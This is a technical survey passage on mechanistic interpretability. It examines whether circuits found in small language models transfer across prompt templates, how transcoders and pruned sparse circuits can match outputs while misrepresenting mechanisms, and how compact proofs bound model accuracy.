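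For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher report that circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, did not reach the target of an average unfaithfulness below 0.2.

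They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". Different templates use different circuits, and the number of templates is unlimited, so no dataset can cover them all. They also warn that someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't rely on the edit to work on unfamiliar templates.

One of their examples shows how badly a circuit can do on a different prompt. They found one circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent". On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but with the senators circuit, the wrong form led by 22 points. The teachers circuit mostly worked on the senators prompt, where the right form's lead fell only from 35 to 26 points. This is a single pair of prompts, and circuits for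 single prompts can be erratic, as the previous section showed.

The two prompts also pose different problems. In the first, the verb has to agree with "senators", which is several words back, so the model has to carry the noun's number forward. In the second, the verb has to agree with "parent", which is the last word, so the model can read the number off the current token. It isn't surprising that a small model handles these differently, even though English grammar treats both as agreement with the subject. This distinction might explain the two groups, but that would need checking.

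To conclude "unattainable" from different templates using different circuits, Wu, Tonin and Cevher must also assume that the number of circuits keeps growing as researchers add templates. The agreement dataset has 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and the circuits formed two groups. The conclusion would be right if each new pattern had its own circuit, but if 15 more patterns fell into the same two groups, two circuits might cover most of the task.

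They also tested weight sparsity as a possible remedy, since a model in which most of the weights are zero might lack the capacity for a separate circuit for each template. Other researchers had trained small models of this kind for computer code and found that their circuits were smaller. On a task about closing quotation marks, however, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Increasing the sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the model may have been using the same components for more purposes.

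### A circuit for each prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also find that circuits depend on the prompt, with a method that doesn't use ablation to find them. They start from an attention head that attends from one token to another. They break the head's input into signals, each of which is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along a single direction the head can read. They then remove the signals that contribute most to the attention weight until it falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the cause of the head's attention and repeat the analysis for the components that sent them.

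On IOI, the resulting circuits form clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depends strongly on which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on small changes in wording. Heads receive different signals in different clusters, and Franco and colleagues interpret these as distinct ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but often with language-specific signals.

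Whether two prompts use "the same circuit" therefore depends on whether a circuit includes only the heads or also the signals that pass between them. A French and an English prompt may use the same heads but different signals. The method's circuits also explain why heads attend where they do rather than reproduce the model's output, so they don't directly show how faithful an ordinary IOI circuit would be on another template.

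### How often circuits transfer

Low overlap doesn't prove that a circuit will fail on another template, so the more direct test is to try it. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names involved. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. For comparison, they tested the circuit that they had found on the other variant itself. With $f(C_i,D_j)$ for the score of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

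$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because 200 prompts give only an estimate. To measure this noise, they drew two random samples with replacement from a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded, and its median across variants was 0.056. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors. Across three models, this gave 136 usable pairs of variants:

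| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues emphasise that fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. Counting each direction separately gives 172 successes out of 272, or 63%.

Some of the failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The circuit dedicated to eighth-item questions scored 0.93 on them. Replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused failures in both directions in all three models. The bound on error under a changed distribution doesn't help in such cases, because the original prompts never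 mention Person X.

Other failures are weaker evidence about mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for IOI sentences that name the indirect object before the subject scored 0.59 on its own prompts and 0.52 on sentences with the reverse order. The transfer counts as a failure because the other variant's circuit scored 0.85, but the first circuit was already weak on its own prompts and its score fell only slightly. For addition, no shortfall exceeded about 0.03, yet two pairs still count as transferring in only one direction.

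The test also treats a higher score as better, even above 1, where the circuit exceeds the model's performance. One of the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction was classified that way partly because the transferred circuit scored 0.96 and the dedicated one 1.08, even though the transferred circuit was closer to the model.

The noise floor also doesn't account for how much the circuit itself would change if the search used different prompts. It measures only how much a circuit's score varies with the test prompts. When Rai and colleagues searched for circuits on two halves of the same variant's data, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. Some of the smaller failures may therefore be due to which prompts the search happened to use.

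### Where the IOI circuit carries over

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced two kinds of prompt designed to break the published IOI circuit. The procedure that Wang and colleagues described removes any name that occurs twice, so it should fail if, for instance, both names occur twice. The unmodified circuit still solved both kinds of prompt, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they do on ordinary IOI prompts.

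The circuit also did much better than the full model, whose logit difference fell on the new prompts. The circuit's mechanism carried over, so it still shows what these heads can do, but it no longer matches the model closely enough to predict GPT-2 small's answers. Since the circuit still works when the rest of the model is ablated, components outside it are probably pulling the full model away from the right name. The result also casts doubt on the verbal explanation of the circuit, which implied that the circuit would fail on these prompts.

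The transfer scores of Rai and colleagues contain further evidence that IOI circuits can carry over. The circuit that they found in GPT-2 small on sentences that name the subject first did well on most of the other variants:

| Test prompts | Subject-first circuit | Circuit found on the test variant |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object named first | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Passive sentence | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Extra sentence in the middle | 0.89 | 0.56 |
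| Three people | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On three of the five variants, it beat the circuit the search had found for that variant. GPT-2 small itself gets 95% of the passive prompts right but only 61% of the three-person prompts, so the score on the three-person prompts is harder to interpret.

Circuits can also transfer without sharing most of their edges. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a Jaccard index of 0.36, yet both scored 0.93 on two numbers and 0.90 on three. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions had indices from 0.30 to 0.48, so an index of 0.36 is consistent with either success or failure. This weakens the case for an unattainable task circuit to the extent that the case rests on low overlap, but doesn't eliminate it, because these scores are still averages.

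### Narrowing the claim to a template

A researcher could respond by narrowing the claim from "this circuit implements IOI" to "this circuit implements IOI on sentences of the form 'Then, [A] and [B] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to'". Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits for prompts from the same template were highly similar in most cases, so the narrower claim is more likely to be true.

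A claim limited to one template still covers many sentences. With 100 names, 10 places and 8 objects, this template generates 100 × 99 × 10 × 8 = 792,000 of them. A researcher who finds a circuit on 1,000 of these sentences is making a claim about the other 791,000, and that claim could be wrong. Narrowing the claim also doesn't guarantee good worst-case faithfulness. The ten worst matched IOI sentences in the previous section all shared the "had a lot of fun" wording, so a claim limited to that wording would still include them.

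The drawback is that the claim no longer applies to a paraphrase, and the text a model processes in use doesn't come from templates. A list of separately tested templates is useful if they resemble the expected inputs. Otherwise, the researcher needs evidence that the circuit stays faithful on those inputs, and the results above show that each kind of change needs its own test. For GPT-2 small, switching to the passive voice seems harmless, but replacing names with letters does not.

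### Letting the circuit define the task

Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. The task's boundary would then depend on the model's computation rather than on a researcher's idea of which inputs belong together.

Whether this makes faithfulness true by definition depends on what "engage" means. Suppose an input engages a circuit $C$ if the circuit's output is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's. With $e(x)$ for the error on input $x$ and $D$ for the original set of inputs, the task is

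$$D_C=\{x\in D : e(x)\le\delta\}$$

The largest error on $D_C$ can't exceed $\delta$, so every circuit is faithful to its own task in the worst case. Even a useless circuit meets this standard on the inputs where it happens to match the model. The claim is informative only if the researcher also reports how large $D_C$ is. In the earlier example with 10 bad inputs out of 1,000, she could say that the circuit is within tolerance on every input in a domain that covers 99% of the distribution. This is equivalent to reporting an error rate of 1%, so the worst-case claim has become a tail standard.

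The definition isn't circular if something other than the match in outputs determines which circuit an input engages. This could be the edge scores or the signals that Franco and colleagues trace. The circuit could then fail on an input that engages it, so the claim could turn out to be false.

Rai and colleagues computed edge scores for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, the method mostly separated the two variants without using variant labels. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits were also clearly faithful to different variants. Random groups showed such a split in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also helped the method by setting the number of groups to the number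 of variants.

They leave open how to assign a new input to a group. If this requires edge scores, a researcher has to run the full model on the input first, so she already knows the output and doesn't need the circuit to predict it. She may still be able to use the circuit to learn how the model produces that output and which components she would have to change to alter it.

### Combining several algorithms

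Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, keep the whole domain but let the explanation vary from input to input. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. At a given layer, the network might have added the first two numbers and kept the third separate, or it might not have added anything yet. They represented each possibility as a small causal model and tested it with interchange interventions.

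Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, no informative model was fully accurate. The model in which the first two numbers had been added did better than those that added another pair first, but it worked only for some swaps.

So they assigned different inputs to different models. The procedure runs as follows:

1. For each model, test every pair of inputs in both directions and record how often the swap has the predicted effect.
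2. Rank the inputs by how well their swaps work, and add them to a set one at a time for as long as the set's average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the model with the largest set, remove those inputs, and repeat with the other models.
4. Give any remaining inputs to a trivial model, which says only that the network computes the answer somehow.

The trivial model is always accurate because it claims nothing about the steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report the strength of an explanation alongside its accuracy. Strength is the share of inputs that the trivial model doesn't have to cover. If $\Delta_0$ is the set of inputs left to the trivial model and $N$ is the total number of inputs, then

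$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{|\Delta_0|}{N}$$

A threshold of 1 gives a worst-case standard within each set, and a threshold of 0.9 gives an average-case standard. A researcher can therefore run the same procedure at both thresholds to see how much of the domain they have to exclude to make the stricter claim.

The network was also trained to evaluate logical expressions, a task with only 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, when perfect accuracy was required, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every model and combination covered all the inputs, so an average-case standard would have hidden the differences between them.

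Part of this gain is built into the procedure, because a combination starts with the largest set that any of its models can cover alone, and further models can only add to it. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence. The procedure also scores each set on the same swaps it used to select the inputs. Even if swaps failed at random, it could still find some inputs among which none had failed.

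As with a task defined by its circuit, the explanation predicts something new only if a researcher can say in advance which model applies. To illustrate the idea, Pîslar and colleagues describe a network that adds in a different order depending on whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or larger. Such a rule would cover untested inputs. Their procedure instead returns a list of inputs, which is complete for tasks with 64 or 1,000 inputs. For a task too large to enumerate, a researcher would have to group some of the inputs by which model applies, find a rule that describes the groups, and test it on the remaining inputs.

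## Experiments in which outputs agree but mechanisms differ

Pîslar and colleagues studied which two numbers GPT-2 small adds first. Every order of addition gives the same total, so they could not determine the order from the network's outputs and had to change values inside it. The same difficulty affects any claim about how a model computes something, even if the circuit and the model agree on every input.

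### Two programs that return the larger number

Suppose two programs each take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and begin by setting $g$ to 1 if $x>y$ and to 0 otherwise. Program A then returns $x$ if $g=1$ and $y$ if $g=0$. Program B returns $(x+y+|x-y|)/2$. Both programs return the larger number for every possible pair, and $g$ always has the same value in both. They differ only when someone changes $g$ partway through, for instance with an interchange intervention:

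| Run | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| $x=7,\ y=4$ | $g=1$, returns 7 | $g=1$, returns 7 |
| $x=2,\ y=9$ | $g=0$, returns 9 | $g=0$, returns 9 |
| $x=7,\ y=4$, with $g$ copied from the run above | returns 4 | returns 7 |

Program B computes $g$ but never uses it. Someone who only observed the two programs, including their internal values, would have no evidence of this.

Write $M_{z\leftarrow v}(x)$ for a model's output on $x$ when someone sets its internal variable $z$ to $v$, and $C_{z\leftarrow v}(x)$ for the output of the proposed explanation after the corresponding change. Output agreement on every input means that

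$$M(x)=C(x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

while mechanism agreement means that

$$M_{z\leftarrow v}(x)=C_{z\leftarrow v}(x)\quad\text{for every } x,\ z \text{ and } v$$

where $z$ ranges over the variables that the explanation mentions and $v$ over the permitted values. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so mechanism agreement implies output agreement. The two programs show that the reverse is false.

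### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Trained networks can differ in the same way. A transcoder replaces part of a layer, usually the MLP, with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as imitating the input-output behaviour of the part it replaces. Researchers trace circuits through the features instead of the original neurons.

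Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a network whose mechanism he knew exactly. It returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the two features per coordinate that the formula suggests.

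Olah then replaced some of the training inputs with copies of a single point $p$, which has a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. When the copies made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. This feature responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network hadn't.

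The transcoder learns an extra feature that memorises the point $p$ only if $p$ recurs in the training data and the training penalises having many active features. Without memorisation, $p$ requires three active features, one for each nonzero coordinate, but the extra feature can handle it alone. When Olah varied how often $p$ recurred and how strong the penalty was, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

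A hand-built version with three nonnegative coordinates shows how little this might affect the average error. One feature contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to all three outputs. Each of the other three features contributes to a single output and computes that coordinate minus the other two, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$, so all three are zero at $p$. (Olah's transcoder also shifted its ordinary features so they didn't respond to $p$.) The output is correct at $p$ and on every input with at most one nonzero coordinate. On $(1,1,0)$, however, all four features are zero, so the output is $(0,0,0)$. If each coordinate is nonzero 5% of the time, only about 0.7% of the ordinary inputs have two or more nonzero coordinates.

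A worst-case test over all inputs would detect the extra feature. The feature bends the transcoder's output where the absolute value function is linear, so the two must disagree nearby unless another feature cancels the bend exactly. For a single layer with continuous inputs, agreement on every input can therefore reveal a lot about the mechanism.

The remedy that Olah tried relies on a similar idea. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. In the hand-built version, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 at $p$ lowers all three outputs to 0.9, while the original network lowers only the first. Olah penalised such differences during training. Because computing whole Jacobians is expensive, he estimated the penalty from random directions $v$:

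$$\mathbb{E}_v\big\|J_{\text{network}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\big\|^2$$

This removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three coordinates stayed slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder can match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism by using barely active features with steep slopes. In real models, several features often share the same neurons, which adds interference to the Jacobian, and a transcoder probably shouldn't reproduce that interference.

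Matching Jacobians is still a kind of output agreement, because it compares how outputs respond to changes in the input. It works here because the Jacobians of a single ReLU layer, taken across many inputs, largely reflect the layer's weights. With more layers, different sequences of steps can produce the same overall response.

### A skipped step

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list in different ways. If two algorithms also had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Similarly, a single-layer transcoder has to match the model at each step, but a cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its features can write to all later layers.

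*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network with two layers. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and the network checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The neurons in its first layer compute

$$e_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\qquad e_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

and do the same for $c$ and $d$ to get $e_3$ and $e_4$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

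The cross-layer transcoder was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on active features, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features calculated the final answer directly from the inputs, like a lookup table. The penalty encourages this because letting an active feature write to one more layer adds much less to it than activating another feature.

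Like program B, this transcoder gets the intermediate values right but doesn't use them to compute the answer. If $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, the network's answer is 1. Setting $e_1$ to 0 changes the network's answer to 0, but the transcoder's answer should stay at 1 because the features that produce it depend only on the original inputs. The transcoder therefore meets a worst-case standard with zero error but represents a two-step computation as a single step.

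Evidence from real language models is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers when traced with a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread fairly evenly across layers when traced with a separate transcoder for each layer. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so this shows only that the two methods disagree.

GPT-2 small's greater-than task allows a better comparison, because Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, one of the most influential features in the cross-layer transcoder promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. But Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues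 had combined many. The transcoder's token accuracy was also only 59%, so this is not a case in which the outputs agree.

### Pruned circuits that solve the task differently

Unlike a transcoder, which has its own weights, a circuit consists of parts of the model itself, so those parts might be expected to work as they do in the full model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits easy to read by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

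For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss while every other node stayed at its mean activation. The circuits found in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general code. Gao and colleagues called the circuits necessary and sufficient, because the model could still do the task when they ablated every node outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

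Their best evidence for a mechanism came from a task about closing nested lists. The circuit seemed to measure nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, which someone with the wrong explanation would have been unlikely to predict.

The optimiser, however, rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, whether or not the model gives it for the same reason. In the February 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori examined this problem in one ordinary transformer and three sparse ones, all trained on simple stories, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. The tasks were to choose a pronoun that matches a name, to solve a simplified version of IOI, and to decide whether a sentence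 ends in a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, and the circuits looked interpretable.

One experiment replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The optimiser had combined parts of the model to produce a behaviour that the model would not be expected to have learned. Earlier vision research similarly found that masking parts of a randomly weighted network could produce good performance.

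On the real pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit lacked the nodes that direct this attention to the name, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still produced the right pronoun because the nodes it kept for copying information respond strongly only to names.

Individual nodes also changed roles. In one IOI circuit, a node was negative for women's names after pruning but positive for men's names in the full model. This is fairly weak evidence of a changed role, because adding a constant to the node's value on names could turn one pattern into the other without changing the direction in which the node separates the genders. Another node is stronger evidence, because at the end of the prompt it indicated the first person's gender in the pruned circuit but didn't depend on the first name at all in the full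 model.

The IOI circuits could also fail on new prompts. In "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her". A circuit can predict this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman, so both rules worked. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

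Part of the cause may be a normalisation step that rescales activations before the output. Pruning shrinks the activations, so this step magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. Using the full model's scale instead made the circuits much larger. It also improved their performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues published came from different tasks and training data, so these results don't refute them. jacob_drori also set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

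Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their paper. They concede that the circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that replacing unimportant nodes with randomly drawn activations was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They also argue that pushing a model into unusual states should harm performance much more often than help. That may be true of ablations in general, but an optimiser searches for the exceptions, and the results on the nonsense task suggest that it can find them.

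### What agreement on every input can establish

Worst-case agreement with the model's outputs would have exposed some of these wrong explanations but not others:

| Explanation | Would a test on every input expose it? |
|---|---|
| The memorised data point | Yes, if the inputs vary continuously |
| The nonsense circuit | Yes, because the full model would answer differently |
| The rule based on the second name | Yes, if the domain includes same-gender prompts |
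| The skipped step | No, since it matches on all 16 inputs |
| Program A as an account of program B | No, on any domain |

A commenter on the cross-layer transcoder study suggested testing the skipped step on inputs other than 1 and −1, and thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Those inputs might well expose the lookup table. But Lange, a co-author of the study, replied that two models could multiply any numbers perfectly by different methods, one of them by repeated addition. Their outputs would match on every input, so he regards faithfulness as a stronger claim than correct generalisation.

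The commenter's view is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but the difference in mechanism matters to someone who wants to change the model. An engineer who believed that program B worked like program A might set $g$ to 0 to make B return $y$, but B's output would not change. Agreement on every input in a domain shows that the circuit computes the same function as the model on that domain. If "implements" also means that the circuit describes how the model computes that function, the evidence has to include interventions.

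Faithfulness under interventions can also be measured on average or in the worst case, because an explanation can correctly predict the results of most interventions and still fail on a few. In the comments on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, one researcher explained that ablating everything outside a circuit at once lets the optimiser leave out important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The researcher proposed having an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate so that the loss is as high as possible. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation should then fail. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on individual inputs.

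## What can be proved about every input

A search for the most damaging ablation may miss it, just as a random sample may miss a rare input. If the domain is small, researchers can test every input, as Geiger and colleagues did with their 81. Otherwise they need an argument that covers every input without running the model on each one. Such arguments exist for a few small networks, but they guarantee quite different things.

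### An average accuracy with a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a model makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

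The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the list contains 50 and 48, 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. This is approximate. Copying is unreliable for numbers below 7, although all four numbers are that small on only about one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers also has a slight effect, as does a path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

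The theorems that Gross and colleagues prove all have the form

$$V(M)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(x,M(x))\big]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $P$ makes every input equally likely, so the right-hand side is the model's accuracy. $V$ is a program that takes the model's weights and returns a lower bound on that accuracy. A mathematical argument shows that the bound holds whatever the weights are, so a mistaken explanation can make it low but not false. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations $V$ performs.

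A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy, but it needs about $2^{47}$ operations. The explanation is supposed to help with the programs in between.

### Pessimal ablation

Mean ablation and resample ablation give the unexplained parts of a model ordinary values. Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation gives them the values that harm the model most. This is similar to the worst-swap test that Garriga-Alonso proposed for causal scrubbing, but the program calculates an upper bound on the damage without searching for the worst swap.

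Suppose that on some input the explained parts put the right answer 3 logits ahead of every other answer, and the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 2. The model is then certainly right. If the explained parts gave a lead of only 1, the program would have to count the input as wrong, even if the model gets it right. The final bound is the share of inputs the program counts as right.

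The guarantee therefore combines two of the standards from the earlier sections. It bounds average accuracy, but it relies on worst-case reasoning about whatever the explanation leaves out. A bound of 95% does not identify which inputs are in the other 5%. The guarantee also concerns the right answer, whereas faithfulness concerns the model's answer. Since $f$ can be any score, it could record whether the model agrees with a proposed explanation. The same method would then give a lower bound on how often they agree.

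The first proof that uses the explanation checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list, so a mix of other numbers can't give a worse result than the worst of them would alone. For the list 20, 7, 50, 31, the simplified lists include 20, 20, 50, 31 and 7, 7, 50, 31. If the model is right on every simplified list made from these numbers, it is also right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the lists are. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input.

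To make the proof shorter still, the program can't consider three numbers together. It instead finds the worst contribution of each part separately and adds the results. This is safe, but it may combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the lead of the right answer is the sum of two contributions that depend on the same number:

| | First contribution | Second contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
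| The number is small | 0 | 9 to 11 | At least 9 |
| The number is large | 10 | −1 to 1 | At least 9 |

The lead is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums of the two contributions, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1, so the proof fails. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of the second contribution into the first. The first part is then 10 in both rows and the remainder is never below −1, so the bound is 9.

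### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| What the program does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Checks lists with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Adds separate worst cases, after moving the averages | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Adds separate worst cases without moving the averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
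| Approximates the direct path, with a careful bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Approximates the direct path, with a crude bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

All these bounds are for the same models, which are almost always right, so the differences come from the proofs. A low bound can mean that the explanation is poor or that the program used needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the parts it didn't analyze in detail.

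Across all 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. One group of proofs assumes that only the size of a number affects how much attention it gets. These proofs gave higher bounds for models in which size dominated more strongly, and this accounted for about 40% of the variation in the bounds.

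The reduction in computation is much larger for longer lists. There are $2^{120}$ possible lists of 20 numbers, and trying them all would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The proof that checks simplified lists still guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% and ran in under two minutes. So an explanation can support a claim about a set of inputs too large to test exhaustively.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and approximating the product directly leaves a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

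If 10,000 random errors are each either 1 or −1, their sum is typically around 100 in magnitude, but a proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it shows that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. This is worrying for deeper networks, where errors can compound from layer to layer. One option they mention is to replace worst-case bounds on the noise with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

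### When the proof fails

The models in that study had no MLP, and an MLP is harder to summarise because its neurons aren't linear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had recorded the MLP's outputs on every input to find out what it computes. Yip and colleagues worked out how its 512 neurons compute it. The neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron.

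This explanation leads to a bound that doesn't depend on the input. Let $h$ be the curve, which changes with the numbers being added, and let neuron $i$ measure its height at $\phi_i$ and multiply it by a width $w_i$. The slope of $h$ is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle the curve can't differ from the measured height by more than twice the distance from $\phi_i$. Therefore

$$\Big|\int h(\phi)\,d\phi-\sum_i w_i\,h(\phi_i)\Big|\;\le\;2\sum_i\int_{\text{rectangle } i}|\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi$$

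The right-hand side depends only on the weights, and a program can compute it in one pass over the neurons. With an extra allowance for neurons that don't fit the pattern exactly, the bound was 48% to 70% of the average size of the area. The actual errors were 3% to 5%, so the bound is 10 to 16 times the actual errors. It also covers only one step of the computation and doesn't guarantee that the final answer is right.

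Yip and colleagues also found that, for certain pairs of numbers, the main mechanism scores the right answer barely higher than a wrong one. A weaker second signal in the same neurons makes up for this on exactly those pairs. An explanation that left out the second signal would probably make most of its errors on them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and carrying out one rearrangement after another is equivalent to a third. Their networks receive two rearrangements and have to output the combined one. Other researchers had already published two different explanations of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which draws on both. Their program works as follows:

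1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the lead that the idealised network gives the right answer.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how much the real network's outputs could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pair as right if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

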